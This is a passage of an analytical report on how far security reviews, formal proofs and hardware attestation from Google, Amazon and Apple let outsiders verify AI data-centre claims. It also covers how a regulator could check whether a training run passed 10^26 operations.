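Excluding the public report, that is an average of eight and a half days per consultant, for a service that depends on much of Google's internal infrastructure. The architecture review included the "hardened TPU platform", but the later stages did not cover the chip or its firmware. The review left out the AMD platform that protects the other servers, so its conclusions assume that AMD's isolation works. It also left out the phone apps and the code of ALTS, the protocol Google's servers use to encrypt their connections to each other.

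Google gave the consultants documents, pointed them to the relevant code and answered questions in a chat. They read all of the frontend server's code and thought well of it, apart from a weakness in how it checks phones' certificates.

For other parts of the system, NCC Group's consultants depended on Google. When a program crashes, a computer can save a copy of its memory, called a core dump, for engineers to study. A core dump from Private AI Compute could contain users' messages, and Google said it had switched the feature off. The consultants read the configuration files but had no permission to look inside Google's deployment systems, so Google shared its screen, crashed each of three programs, and showed that no dump appeared. NCC Group had to trust Google's tools for this demonstration and Google's statement that only those three programs handle raw user data.

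The consultants also checked more than 370 internal services that the programs are allowed to contact for any that could leak private data. They had little background on most of the services, and some of the links to descriptions returned nothing. Google acknowledged that a malicious program could ignore the limits on which services it may contact.

### What NCC Group found

NCC Group reported eleven findings. It rated three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational, and none as high or critical. The main ones were:

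| Finding | Risk | What could happen | Google's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two missing limits on how much data the connection software accepts | Medium | An attacker fills a program's memory and stops the service | It is working on both |
| Revealing patterns in the timing of connections | Medium | Someone inside Google matches a request to a phone | The risk is theoretical, because many people use the service at once |
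| No complete record of the steps that set up a connection | Low | Various attacks on the protocol, of unknown difficulty | It is designing a fix |
| A crash tool that displays programs' error messages | Informational | Engineers see user data in the messages | It already removes everything but fixed text from them |

NCC Group took the timing problem more seriously than Google did. If only one phone asked for one of the service's anonymous tokens in the seconds before a request arrived, the request probably came from that phone. Someone who regularly uploads large documents would be easier to identify. NCC Group called this the most prominent remaining risk to privacy because one insider could in principle attempt the attack alone, probably unnoticed, although the number of users makes it difficult.

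The relay's protection is also limited because either of its operators, Cloudflare or Fastly, could work with Google to identify users. Doing so would break the relay company's contract and, if it became public, damage that company's reputation and Google's. NCC Group thought a court order was the most likely cause.

Several smaller observations concern the checks an outsider would rely on. For example, a function meant to confirm that a machine's attestation belongs to the current connection reports success when it has no successful attestation to check. NCC Group did not count this as a vulnerability, because other code should prevent the situation, but advised Google to make the function fail instead.

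The procedure for tracing a program in the ledger back to its source code had similar weaknesses. Google's instructions did not explain how an auditor could recognize the genuine signing keys, so the procedure would also have succeeded with an attacker's keys. One tool repeated whatever the user typed, and the consultants used this to make it display a fake program identifier as valid. Google says it has fixed the tool. The consultants could not tell whether the ledger covered every configuration file that affects security. The full check also required access to Google's internal systems, so Google decided who could carry it out.

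NCC Group reviewed this procedure while Google was still developing it, and the flaws it found look fairly easy to fix. Finding them was probably the most useful part of the review for outsiders, because auditors can do little with a ledger if they can't tell who signed it.

### "Unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so"

NCC Group concluded that Google had "robustly limited" the risk to users' data, unless Google as a whole decides to expose it. It also described how Google could do so. Google would run a frontend server that secretly copies users' requests, Borg Prime would issue that server a fraudulent authorization token, and Keystore would accept the token and decrypt the phones' data. The only remaining protection would be the relay, which would still hide users' internet addresses.

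No single insider should be able to do this, because Google manages Borg Prime, Keystore and the TPU hardware under separate procedures, each designed to stop one dishonest employee.

NCC Group calls Google's power unavoidable because a chip has to see data in order to compute with it, and whoever designs the chip could add a hidden channel that copies the data out. Two cryptographic methods could avoid this in theory. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting them. Multi-party computation splits the work among several companies so that none sees the real data unless enough of them cooperate. Both can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. NCC Group knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had failed to use.

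The argument is convincing for the TPU but weaker for Borg Prime. Google would have to plan a leak through the silicon before manufacture, and the evidence would remain in the chips. Leaking data through Borg Prime would only require Google to approve different software, which it could change back the same afternoon. Google has power over the silicon because it designs the chip, but it has power over Borg Prime only because the service was designed so that the phone relies on Google to check the servers.

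Google has promised to let outsiders examine the servers' signed measurements, which would make misuse of Borg Prime much easier to detect. NCC Group expects that even cooperation under a court order would then be detectable.

### The review of Nitro

Amazon hired NCC Group in late 2022 to review the design of Nitro, especially the commands Amazon's administrators use to manage servers. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of the report, describes several weeks of discussion and analysis and further review over several months, but does not give the number of person-days.

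The review tested seven claims, which Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, lists in English. In short:

1. No employee of the cloud provider can log in to the underlying server.
2. No administrative command can reach customers' content on the server.
3. No employee can reach content on the server's own storage or on encrypted network disks.
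4. No employee can reach encrypted data as they cross the network.
5. Administrative commands always require authentication and authorization.
6. Amazon always logs access to these commands.
7. Servers run only tested and signed software from an authorized deployment service, and no employee can put code on them directly.

NCC Group found that Nitro's design fully supported all seven. Its account adds some detail to Amazon's. Administrators receive short-lived digital tokens that work only for particular commands and machines. Quotas limit how many machines one person can affect in a given period, so a malicious administrator could do only about as much damage as a small hardware failure. The design also rules out emergency procedures that bypass the protections, and special software versions for a single instance. If Amazon keeps to that last rule, it cannot quietly give one customer's server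 different software from the rest.

The evidence for all this came from Amazon. The reviewers interviewed several senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and watched demonstrations by screen sharing. They used an Amazon system to read five internal documents, one of them partly redacted by Amazon, and made no copies. They did no hands-on testing and did not examine any component's implementation in depth. NCC Group states that it cannot vouch for the accuracy of what Amazon told it or confirm that the real system matches the design.

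NCC Group also excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro Cards with their software, and the physical security of the data centers. The Nitro Controller, which AWS describes as the root of trust for the whole server, is a Nitro Card. The reviewers considered secure boot as part of the design but did not check the Nitro Controller, which secure boot depends on.

The review is still some evidence, because a design with a hidden way in for administrators would have failed it, and Amazon's engineers would have had to lie consistently to experienced questioners to conceal one. But it supports the claim that Nitro's design has no operator access much better than the claim that the actual system has none. Liguori wrote that NCC Group had "affirmed our claims", which leaves out this difference.

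NCC Group gave no assurance about later changes to Nitro, including policy changes forced on Amazon. This is a milder version of its warning about Google as a whole organization. NCC Group also relied partly on incentives, arguing that accessing customers' data would hurt Amazon's business. The argument is reasonable for most customers' files, but it would reassure a regulator less if Amazon had something of its own to hide.

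None of the seven claims mentions accelerators. But AWS cites the "independent affirmation" on the same page where it says its operators cannot reach data that customers send to an accelerator, so a reader could easily conclude that NCC Group had checked that claim too.

### How the Nitro Isolation Engine works

Amazon has since produced stronger evidence about part of the hypervisor, one of the components NCC Group left out. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes this part as a small program, written in the Rust language, whose only job is to keep virtual machines apart from each other and from the rest of the hypervisor. The engine became generally available in June 2026 on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's newest general-purpose processor, and customers cannot turn it off on those servers.

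The idea goes back to 1981, when the computer scientist John Rushby proposed a "separation kernel" that enforces isolation and does nothing else. In Amazon's version, the hypervisor still determines when to create a virtual machine and how much memory to give it, but it must send each request to the engine, which checks the request before carrying it out. Only the engine controls the tables the processor uses to determine which physical memory each virtual machine may use, so even a hypervisor that an attacker has taken over can't read a customer's memory directly.

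Keeping the engine small made a proof feasible. Formal verification covers every situation a program could meet, provided its assumptions hold, whereas testing covers only some. Amazon's team used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of an argument against the rules of logic. The model and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*) and had grown to about 330,000 by the middle of 2026.

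### What the proof establishes

For each request that the engine accepts, the team wrote a contract with a precondition, which must be true before the code runs, and a postcondition, which must be true afterward. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* gives the example of a virtual processor that asks the engine to switch it on. The processor must already be on to make the request, so the contract requires the engine to return an error code and leave everything else unchanged.

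To prove that the code meets its contract, the team works backward to the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition that guarantees the code will succeed. Suppose a line of code adds two numbers, x and y, and can store results up to 255. The weakest precondition is x + y ≤ 255. If the contract guarantees that neither number exceeds 100, their sum is at most 200 and the proof succeeds. If the contract allows each number to reach 150, the sum could be 300 and the proof fails, even if no tester tried numbers that large.

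A successful proof also shows that the code always finishes, never stops with a runtime error, and never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Amazon's team calls this functional correctness. The proof does not by itself show that the engine keeps secrets, because the contract that the code follows could allow a leak.

The team therefore proved confidentiality separately, through a property called noninterference. Suppose two machines each have a public register, which an observer can see, and a private one. Both run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register holds 1.

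| Machine | Private register | Public register before | Public register after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The observer cannot tell A from B before the program runs but can afterward, and so learns what the private registers hold. Noninterference rules this out. The team had to prove that if an observer cannot distinguish two states, the observer still cannot distinguish them after the engine performs the same operation on both, whatever that operation is. The team also proved integrity, meaning that an operation on one virtual machine never changes the private state of another.

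A virtual machine has to reveal some information to do useful work, so the specification lists the information flows that the proof permits. An auditor would need to read this list carefully, because any leak on it counts as correct behavior under the proof.

The proof does not yet cover the whole engine. In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues report that it covers the main requests for managing virtual machines, power management, utility functions and some memory-fault handling. They have yet to add PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller, which passes signals from devices to virtual machines. Accelerators normally connect to their host as PCI devices, so the part of the engine that matters most for a Trainium server appears to lack a proof. Such a server would also need a Graviton5 host to have the engine.

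The proof covers much of one component of the hypervisor, so Amazon is being generous when it calls the result the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. The rest of the hypervisor remains unverified, but it no longer has direct access to customers' data, so an error there should now do less harm.

### What the proof assumes

Amazon's proof depends on several assumptions. One is that the Graviton5 hardware behaves as the team specified. The proof would not cover a flaw in the processor or a hidden feature that Amazon had built into it. Another is that the Rust compiler correctly translates the source code into machine code. The team also had to describe the meaning of Rust in Isabelle's language, and simplified the task by writing the engine in a restricted part of Rust.

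The team used two other tools to verify the locks that coordinate processor cores. One was Verus, which *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes as a tool that automatically checks Rust code against a mathematical specification.

There is some evidence that proofs of this kind work in practice. Researchers used Isabelle to verify seL4, a small operating system kernel, with a proof of about the same size. According to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*, seL4's developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of its code.

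Some projects no longer need the assumption about the compiler. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the software behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents worked from machine code for 64-bit Arm processors, the family that includes Graviton5. They wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, another proof assistant, which the team published.

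A proof about machine code also helps with attestation, because an outsider could compare the hash of the proved file with the attested measurement without first compiling source code.

### Whether an outsider can rerun it

Anyone with the files could easily rerun Amazon's proof. Isabelle is free and open source, and Amazon Science reports that an earlier version of the proof, about 250,000 lines long, took half an hour to check on an ordinary laptop. Amazon has also released AutoCorrode, the library its team built for reasoning about Rust.

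In June 2026, Saidi wrote that Amazon planned to make the engine's source code and proofs available to third parties for inspection, but gave no date. "Third parties" could mean the public or a few reviewers chosen by Amazon. PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a 2026 tutorial where attendees could try exercises based on real examples from the proof. The exercises would help them judge the method, but not check the complete result.

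An outsider with the files would not have to trust Amazon's logic, because Isabelle checks it, but would still have to read the specifications to find out whether Amazon had proved the right thing. That would take a lot of work, because the specifications of the processor, the code and the security properties make up much of the total length. By comparison, the Signal proofs require a reader to trust about 26,000 lines, a small fraction of their length.

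None of this would show that a particular server is running the verified engine. The engine is part of the Nitro Hypervisor, which EC2's attestation documents do not measure and which Amazon can replace while instances are running. Amazon says it will maintain the proofs as it adds features, but a customer could not detect a version whose proofs were out of date, or a server running different code.

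Amazon could reduce this problem by measuring the engine, putting the result in attestation documents, and publishing the expected value with the proof and the source code. A regulator would then depend on Amazon's hardware to report the measurement correctly, but no longer on Amazon's description of what the code does.

Earlier proofs have the same limit. Wilson (2026) mentions that Amazon had already proved properties of early boot firmware and of the part of the Nitro Controller that receives administrative commands. These proofs concern some of the most sensitive code in the server, so it matters more whether the server runs the proved version.

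### Independent tests

An outside party could also test the hardware directly. NCC Group did not do this in its reviews for Google and Amazon. It worked on Google's Private AI Compute remotely and excluded the Nitro Cards from the Amazon review. It advised Google to have the running system tested to confirm that the controls work as designed.

Wilson's 2026 slides give Amazon's own list of "independent validation" for Nitro. The four entries are a white paper on the isolation engine, another on Nitro's security design, Amazon's service terms and the NCC Group review. Amazon wrote the first three. The list includes no laboratory examination of a Nitro Card or a Trainium chip.

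The Fraunhofer AISEC tests of OpenTitan show what such an examination could involve. To test a TPU or Trainium chip the same way, a laboratory would first have to obtain one. It can buy an Nvidia GPU, but Google and Amazon have mostly rented out access to their accelerators and kept the chips in their own buildings. A regulator could solve this by requiring the companies to hand over samples that it chooses, along with the documents a laboratory needs to interpret them.

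Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws, are useful mainly for the parts that outsiders can reach. Google has promised to reward reports of flaws in Private AI Compute through its existing Vulnerability Rewards Program. Researchers can study the open-source library that connects phones to the service, and several of the problems NCC Group found were there. A bounty doesn't by itself give anyone access to a TPU in a locked building. It also pays for flaws that let an attacker break the company's rules, so a researcher could not expect a reward for pointing out that Google can approve different software.

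Physical tests matter because research in 2025 showed that someone with physical access can defeat some commercial trusted execution environments, and the operator always has that access.

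## What a regulator can infer from a firm's attestation about itself

Parties other than the operator could also falsify an attestation. The holder of a chip's identity keys could do it without touching the machine, and the holder of the firmware signing key could do it with an update. A regulator therefore needs to know how many firms would have to be dishonest for a false attestation to pass, and whether the firm under investigation could produce one alone.

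### The smallest set of dishonest firms

To measure this, the regulator can list every way false information could pass its checks and note which firms would have to take part in each. The firm under investigation belongs in every group because it has the reason to lie. Nvidia could sign dishonest firmware on its own initiative, but it would gain little by covering for a customer that hadn't asked. The firm can deceive the regulator alone if the smallest group has one member, and needs an accomplice if it has two.

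The table applies this to Google training Gemini on its own TPUs and to an AI company training a model on Nvidia GPUs in its own building. It assumes that the regulator runs its own verifier and that Google signs the TPU's firmware, which Google has not confirmed.

| Way to mislead the regulator | Role it requires | Gemini on Google's TPUs | A company's model on its own Nvidia GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
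| Certify a key that belongs to no chip, and sign false statements with it | Holder of the identity keys | Google | The company and Nvidia |
| Run firmware that records false measurements, and list it as correct | Holder of the firmware signing key, and source of the reference values | Google | The company and Nvidia |
| Tamper with a chip or extract its key | Operator | Google | The company, if it finds an attack that works |
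| Leave some machines out of the report | Operator | Google | The company |

Google can do everything in its column alone, so the smallest set of firms that could fake an attestation has one member. Giving one role to an outsider would not change that. If an independent laboratory supplied the reference values, Google could no longer list firmware that produces false reports as correct, but it could still certify a key for a chip that does not exist. The smallest set would have more than one member only if every way of faking an attestation required a second firm.

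The firmware route is hard to close because firmware takes part in attesting to itself and may hide its own faults, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out. This RAND working paper also considers what happens if chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all work together against a verifier, which it treats as an unusual case that would take a coordinated government effort. With Gemini, Google is the designer, the cloud provider and the user, and it doesn't need the manufacturer's help for any route in the table.

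If a customer is training a model on a Trainium instance, a false attestation about that instance would require both Amazon and the customer to take part, but it would require only Amazon if Amazon is training a model of its own.

### Employees, outsiders and the firm itself

The machines can be secure even if the set has only one member. The signing key for Titan's firmware is controlled by a quorum, so several people have to take part in a change, which hinders a dishonest engineer or an outside attacker. But they all work for Google, and if its management wanted a change, they would approve it as part of their job, perhaps without knowing what it was for. NCC Group excluded this case from its favorable conclusion.

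How much a regulator can infer from Google's attestations about itself depends on the rule. If a law required Google to protect its model weights from thieves, Google and the regulator would want the same thing. The attestations would then be good evidence, because they guard against the same people the regulator is worried about. If a law required Google to report large training runs or to delay a profitable model, Google might gain by breaking it, and the regulator could infer little about whether it had from Google's controls on its employees.

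### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a regulator asks Google whether a training run passed 10²⁶ operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report runs above that threshold. A pod, Google's largest tightly connected group of TPU 8t chips, has 9,600 chips. Gupta and Mugazambi report a peak speed of 12.6 petaflops per chip, or 12.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 4-bit numbers.

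1. The pod's peak speed is 9,600 × 12.6 × 10¹⁵ = 1.21 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or 121 exaflops.
2. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilization, the pod performs 0.4 × 1.21 × 10²⁰ = 4.84 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
3. It reaches the threshold after 10²⁶ ÷ (4.84 × 10¹⁹) = 2.07 million seconds.
4. A day has 86,400 seconds, so that is about 24 days.

Higher precision makes the run slower. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* explains that the same circuits do twice as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones per cycle. For the 16-bit row below, I assume that the speed halves again, as it nearly does on Trainium2.

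| Number format | Pod's peak speed | Time to 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 121 exaflops | 24 days |
| 8-bit | about 60 exaflops | 48 days |
| 16-bit | about 30 exaflops | 96 days |

A real run mixes number formats. It may use 4-bit numbers for most of the multiplication while keeping a precise 32-bit copy of the model's weights. A regulator who knew that one pod had trained a model for 40 days would therefore have to ask about the formats before deciding whether the run had passed the threshold.

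The threshold was much harder to reach when the order set it. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper on cloud companies as intermediaries for regulators, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) estimated that reaching it would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs 90 days at 34% utilization. That looks high, because about 38,000 would be enough at the H100's advertised 16-bit speed and the same utilization. Even 38,000 is four times the number of chips in a TPU 8t pod. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computing power required for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

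The 40% utilization figure is also a guess. Baker and colleagues cite utilization from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the hardware, the workload and how well engineers have tuned it. With 4-bit numbers, a pod that ran for 30 days could have performed anything from 3 × 10²⁴ operations (at 1%) to 2.8 × 10²⁶ (at 90%), so a regulator that knew the exact number of chips and days could still be unable to answer its question.

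The rule also has to define which operations count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. Engineers include these repeated calculations when they count the operations the hardware performs, but not when they count the operations the model requires. If a developer recalculates all the intermediate results, the hardware performs about a third more operations. A run with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations by the hardware count would then have only 0.9 × 10²⁶ by the model count, so a company could honestly report a number on either side of the threshold.

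Finally, Google supplies the figure for peak speed. Baker and colleagues warn that a chip designer could state false specifications to defeat this sort of calculation. To check the specifications, a regulator could compare the chip with known ones or have a laboratory examine its circuits. The risk is probably small for TPUs, because Google sells their use and would rather overstate their speed. Overstating it would make the regulator's estimate too high, which would not help Google hide a run.

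### What an honest attestation leaves open

Suppose Google is entirely honest and every TPU has a working root of trust. The regulator then receives a true record of the software that each reporting machine loaded at start-up. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier paper on verifying AI agreements says that governments would need to know where AI chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting models can do. The next table breaks down the part of this information that is relevant to 10²⁶ operations.

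| What the regulator needs to know | Does an honest boot attestation show it? | Other possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist | No | Broadcom's and TSMC's production records |
| Which machines the firm left out | No | Production records compared with inspections |
| What low-level software the reporting machines loaded | Yes, at start-up | Inspection of sample machines |
| How long the chips worked, and how hard | No | Scheduling logs, power meters, counters inside the chips |
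| Whether they were training a model or answering users | Only if the measurements include the AI program, and often not even then | Patterns in power use and network traffic |
| Which jobs belonged to the same run | No | Scheduling logs, saved copies of the model, interviews with staff |

Measuring the training program would not show how large a model is being trained or for how long. The same program can train a small model for an hour or a large one for a month, depending on the settings and data it reads later. The measurement also describes only the start of a job that may last 24 days. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier would need proof that the approved firmware was present the whole time. This matters in practice because Amazon already replaces its hypervisor while customers' work continues.

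Accelerators could report more than this. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss hardware that would let a developer prove how much computing power it had used in training. Baker and colleagues outline a certificate, signed by the chips, that would tie a finished model to the code and data used to produce it. They say it is still unsolved how the software could recognize a model's weights or data if a dishonest developer had disguised them. On a TPU, Google would presumably write and sign the software that issued the certificates, so the smallest set would still have one member.

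**Omitted machines.** The easiest way for a firm to hide a run would probably be to leave some machines out of its attestation. By You's estimate, nearly 1.3 million TPUs of several types shipped in six months. A pod of 9,600 is about 0.7% of that total, so a regulator who had accounted for 99% of the chips could still have missed enough to pass the threshold in under a month. The pod would use a lot of electricity, but it would not stand out on a campus with dozens of others.

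Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that the firm has described its declared work accurately, checking that this work follows the rules, looking for undeclared work in known data centers, and looking for hidden data centers. A firm can conceal a violation by defeating any one of these checks, and it would choose the weakest. Boot attestation helps with the first task and, if every known machine has to report, with the third. Better attestation therefore adds little until the regulator can also count the chips.

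A developer could split a training run between two cloud companies, using one TPU pod for 13 days and then doing the same amount of computing in the other company's data center. Each provider would see about 5.4 × 10²⁵ of the run's 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also report the rate at which a customer uses computing power. In this example, that rate would show both providers that the customer was working fast enough to reach the full total.

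### Reasons to give the firm's word some weight

Google would have to keep a false attestation secret, and many people work on its models. Baker and colleagues counted 1,254 named contributors in a paper on Gemini and 287 in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, not including most data center staff. They also interviewed someone with experience in chip manufacturing, who said that many people at the factory would normally learn of a change to a chip's design because the change goes through approvals and tests.

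A deception is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 5% with 5 people, about 40% with 50, and over 99% with 500.

But people can work on a training run without knowing that the firm has lied about it. Hundreds of engineers could work on a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations while a handful of managers told the regulator that it had stopped at 0.9 × 10²⁶. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees the firm's declarations in confidence, so that an engineer could recognize a false number. They also propose regular private meetings between employees and the verifier, and financial rewards. The US securities regulator awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will be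 able to notice a false declaration.

Large companies have kept such secrets before. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. People inside the company knew, but the deception continued for years and was exposed after outside researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road. The cars' own software misled the regulators, much as firmware written to report falsely would in an accelerator.

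Signed attestations would make lying riskier for the firm, even if it holds all the keys. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime. A firm can blame a clerk for a wrong total in a spreadsheet, but it would find it much harder to claim that it had signed firmware that produces false measurements by accident. The regulator would also have the signed records, so the firm could not change its story if a whistleblower or an electricity bill later contradicted them. Nor could it blame a supplier. By contrast, when one firm runs the data center and another trains the model, the regulator may have to work out which of them broke the rules.

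Google's large customers, such as Anthropic, know how many TPUs they rent and how fast those chips run, so Google would have difficulty misstating the chip's performance. EC2 customers can check the measurements of their own instances. Such checks might well reveal a fault in software that everyone uses. But customers can't see the machines on which Google trains Gemini, and Google could run different firmware on them.

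A few firms are easier to inspect than thousands. Nvidia sells chips to many buyers, sometimes through resellers, and may not know where a chip ends up. Until 2026, Google kept nearly all its TPUs in buildings it controlled and needed an inventory to run them. An inspector with legal authority could ask for that inventory, choose a building at random and count the pods there. If Google had left one pod in a hundred off the list, an inspector who checked 70 randomly chosen pods against it would have about an even chance of finding an omission, assuming Google could not keep the inspector out of any room.

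These arguments support relying on Google's attestations as one part of a wider inquiry, but most of them hold only if someone else can collect evidence that could prove Google wrong.

### When the chipmaker can contradict the operator

An AI company that runs its own Nvidia GPUs has less control over the evidence than a cloud company that designs its own chips. Suppose the AI company has bought 40,000 GPUs but declares 30,000, few enough to stay under the threshold in a given period. The regulator can ask Nvidia how many it sold to the company. The keys that Nvidia certifies and the firmware it signs also limit what the company can fake.

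Nvidia can contradict the company about which chips it bought and what firmware they should run, but not about what they computed, because it normally has no access to a customer's training jobs. If a company bought its chips openly, ran approved firmware and lied about the length of a training run, its electricity supplier would be more likely than Nvidia to have evidence of the lie.

Nvidia's independence is also limited, because it would be reluctant to accuse a customer that spends billions of dollars with it. Baker and colleagues also consider that a chipmaker might collude with a chip's operator, especially if both are in the same country, and they advise verifiers not to trust even the chip's stated speed.

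The GPU sits in the company's own building, so its protections have to withstand attacks by the company. Security experts interviewed for the RAND paper often recommended a separate region of the chip dedicated to security, but Baker and colleagues found that Nvidia's GPUs used a processor with broader duties. If the company finds an attack that works, it can forge an attestation without Nvidia's help, which reduces the smallest set of parties able to forge one from two to one.

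A regulator could check Google's chip count against Broadcom's, much as it could check an Nvidia buyer's count against Nvidia's. Broadcom ships the TPUs and knows how many it has delivered, although it too would hesitate to offend a major customer. The regulator has no such second source for the identity keys, the firmware or the reference values, so it would have far less evidence for checking Google's account of what those chips loaded.

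### How governance researchers see custom chips and cloud companies

AI governance researchers have written more about rival governments than about hyperscalers, but their hardest case, in which the verifier doesn't trust the chip's designer, resembles Google's. Baker and colleagues warn that such a designer could abuse its authority to sign firmware, hide a backdoor in the design, supply false reference values or misstate the chip's speed. They think all four problems may be solvable, but at considerable cost. Security features built into a chip are difficult to repair later, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend several independent kinds of evidence, including readings from devices outside the chips that monitor network traffic or power. They expect a determined government to be able to evade the technical methods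 until those methods improve. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner, though nobody knows how reliable they would be.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin School, is more hopeful. It deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about the difficulty of verification and still outlines approaches that could work for several kinds of international agreement. It also argues that near-term research and changes in government policy could make later verification cheaper and ease states' security concerns.

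Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to keep records of their customers' computing, check some of their claims and report suspected violations, as banks do with money transfers. Providers already have much of the necessary data in their billing records, which customers can hardly alter. Heim and colleagues cite software that used hardware measurements to distinguish ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, but they warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer.

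This plan depends on the provider and the developer being different companies. Heim and colleagues anticipated cases where they are the same, and argued that an AI company should not escape the rules by describing its computing as internal. Closing that loophole would require Google to keep records on Gemini. But Google would also check those records and decide whether anything in them looked suspicious, so they wouldn't be independent.

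In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest that a national regulator could use cloud companies as trusted intermediaries, while rival governments may have no intermediary that they all trust. A national regulator investigating Gemini also lacks a trusted intermediary if Google is the only cloud company involved. Petrie and Aarne's solution is a separate, open-source processor that monitors each accelerator from inside a sealed enclosure and that parties other than the chip's owner could help control.

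Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that existing commercial security would be enough, because chipmakers design for less determined attackers, hurry to release new products and sell to buyers who are poorly equipped to judge security. They consider open projects such as Caliptra and OpenTitan a better start, but add that even an open design could hide a subtle weakness. To deal with machines that a firm leaves out of its attestation, they propose registers of chip factories, chips and data centers.

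*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes statements such hardware could support, such as that a model's training used fewer than a certain number of operations, or that nobody had trained a larger model on a particular set of chips. The second statement covers only the chips in the set, so the regulator would still need the register. The paper also acknowledges that inspections and whistleblower rewards might make the special hardware unnecessary if the parties trust each other enough. A national regulator that can enter Google's data centers and question its staff under oath is closer to that situation than two rival governments are.

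## Systems that divide trust between several firms

A company that rents machines from a competitor has a commercial reason to want evidence the competitor can't produce by itself. Apple is in that position. In June 2026 it extended Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs AI features too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, to Google's data centers. The service had previously run only on servers that Apple built around its own chips.

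According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the machines at Google handle the hardest requests, such as those that need complex reasoning or require the model to operate other software. Three companies supply the main parts. Nvidia's GPUs run the model, Intel's processors use its TDX technology to isolate the virtual machines, and Google's Titan chip controls start-up. Apple built the models with Google, using the technology behind Gemini.

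### How Apple checks Google's machines

Ivan Krstić, who leads Apple's security engineering, described the service at an industry summit that month. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) covers the talk. Together with Apple's own account, it suggests that a request goes roughly like this:

1. A server sends the phone an attestation of its software.
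2. The phone compares the measurements with a public log and continues only if Apple has approved the software.
3. The phone sends the request through another company's relay with an anonymous credential, so that Apple can't link it to a user.
4. A separate process on the server does the first reading of the incoming data, so a flaw there exposes less of the machine.
5. The GPU runs the model. The server's keys are in a different virtual machine, which receives no data from outside.
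6. The server keeps no user data after it has answered, and it regularly replaces the running copy of the model software.

When Google launched its own Private AI Compute, the phone relied on Google's internal systems to judge most of the servers, whereas Apple's phones use a list that Apple publishes. Apple also requires attestation of the host, the Google-operated software underneath the virtual machine. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say the two companies developed an open-source version of this host software for the service, so outsiders can inspect it too.

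Apple also guards against tampered hardware by keeping an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple tracks each physical component itself rather than relying on Google's attestation. Apple hasn't explained in detail how it uses the ledger, but the ledger could stop one serious attack, in which someone buys an Intel server, extracts its attestation key in a private laboratory and uses the key to imitate one of Apple's servers. Intel's signature would be valid, but the processor would not be in the ledger. The attacker would need the key of a listed machine, and the listed machines are in Google's buildings.

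The other safeguard applies to any component that could leak users' data if compromised. Apple attests the software for these components using "at least two separate roots of trust from independent vendors". For example, Titan and the Intel processor might both report on a server's boot firmware. If Google made Titan report a false measurement, the processor's report would contradict it.

Apple doesn't say which two roots cover which component. This matters most for the GPU, which processes every prompt, because Nvidia is the only obvious source of a signed statement about its firmware. InfoQ also names DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates, as an independent attester for Google Cloud. But a certificate company can normally confirm only whose key signed a statement, not whether the statement is true.

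### Who approves the software and who may inspect it

The arrangement protects users better against Google than against Apple. Apple devices accept only software that Apple has approved, so Google can't install a version that copies users' requests, even though it runs the building. Apple could approve such a version itself, and the three hardware suppliers would have no reason to object, because their chips would report it correctly. Apple would have to publish the program, and researchers might then find the copying code, but Apple also writes the phone software that checks the log.

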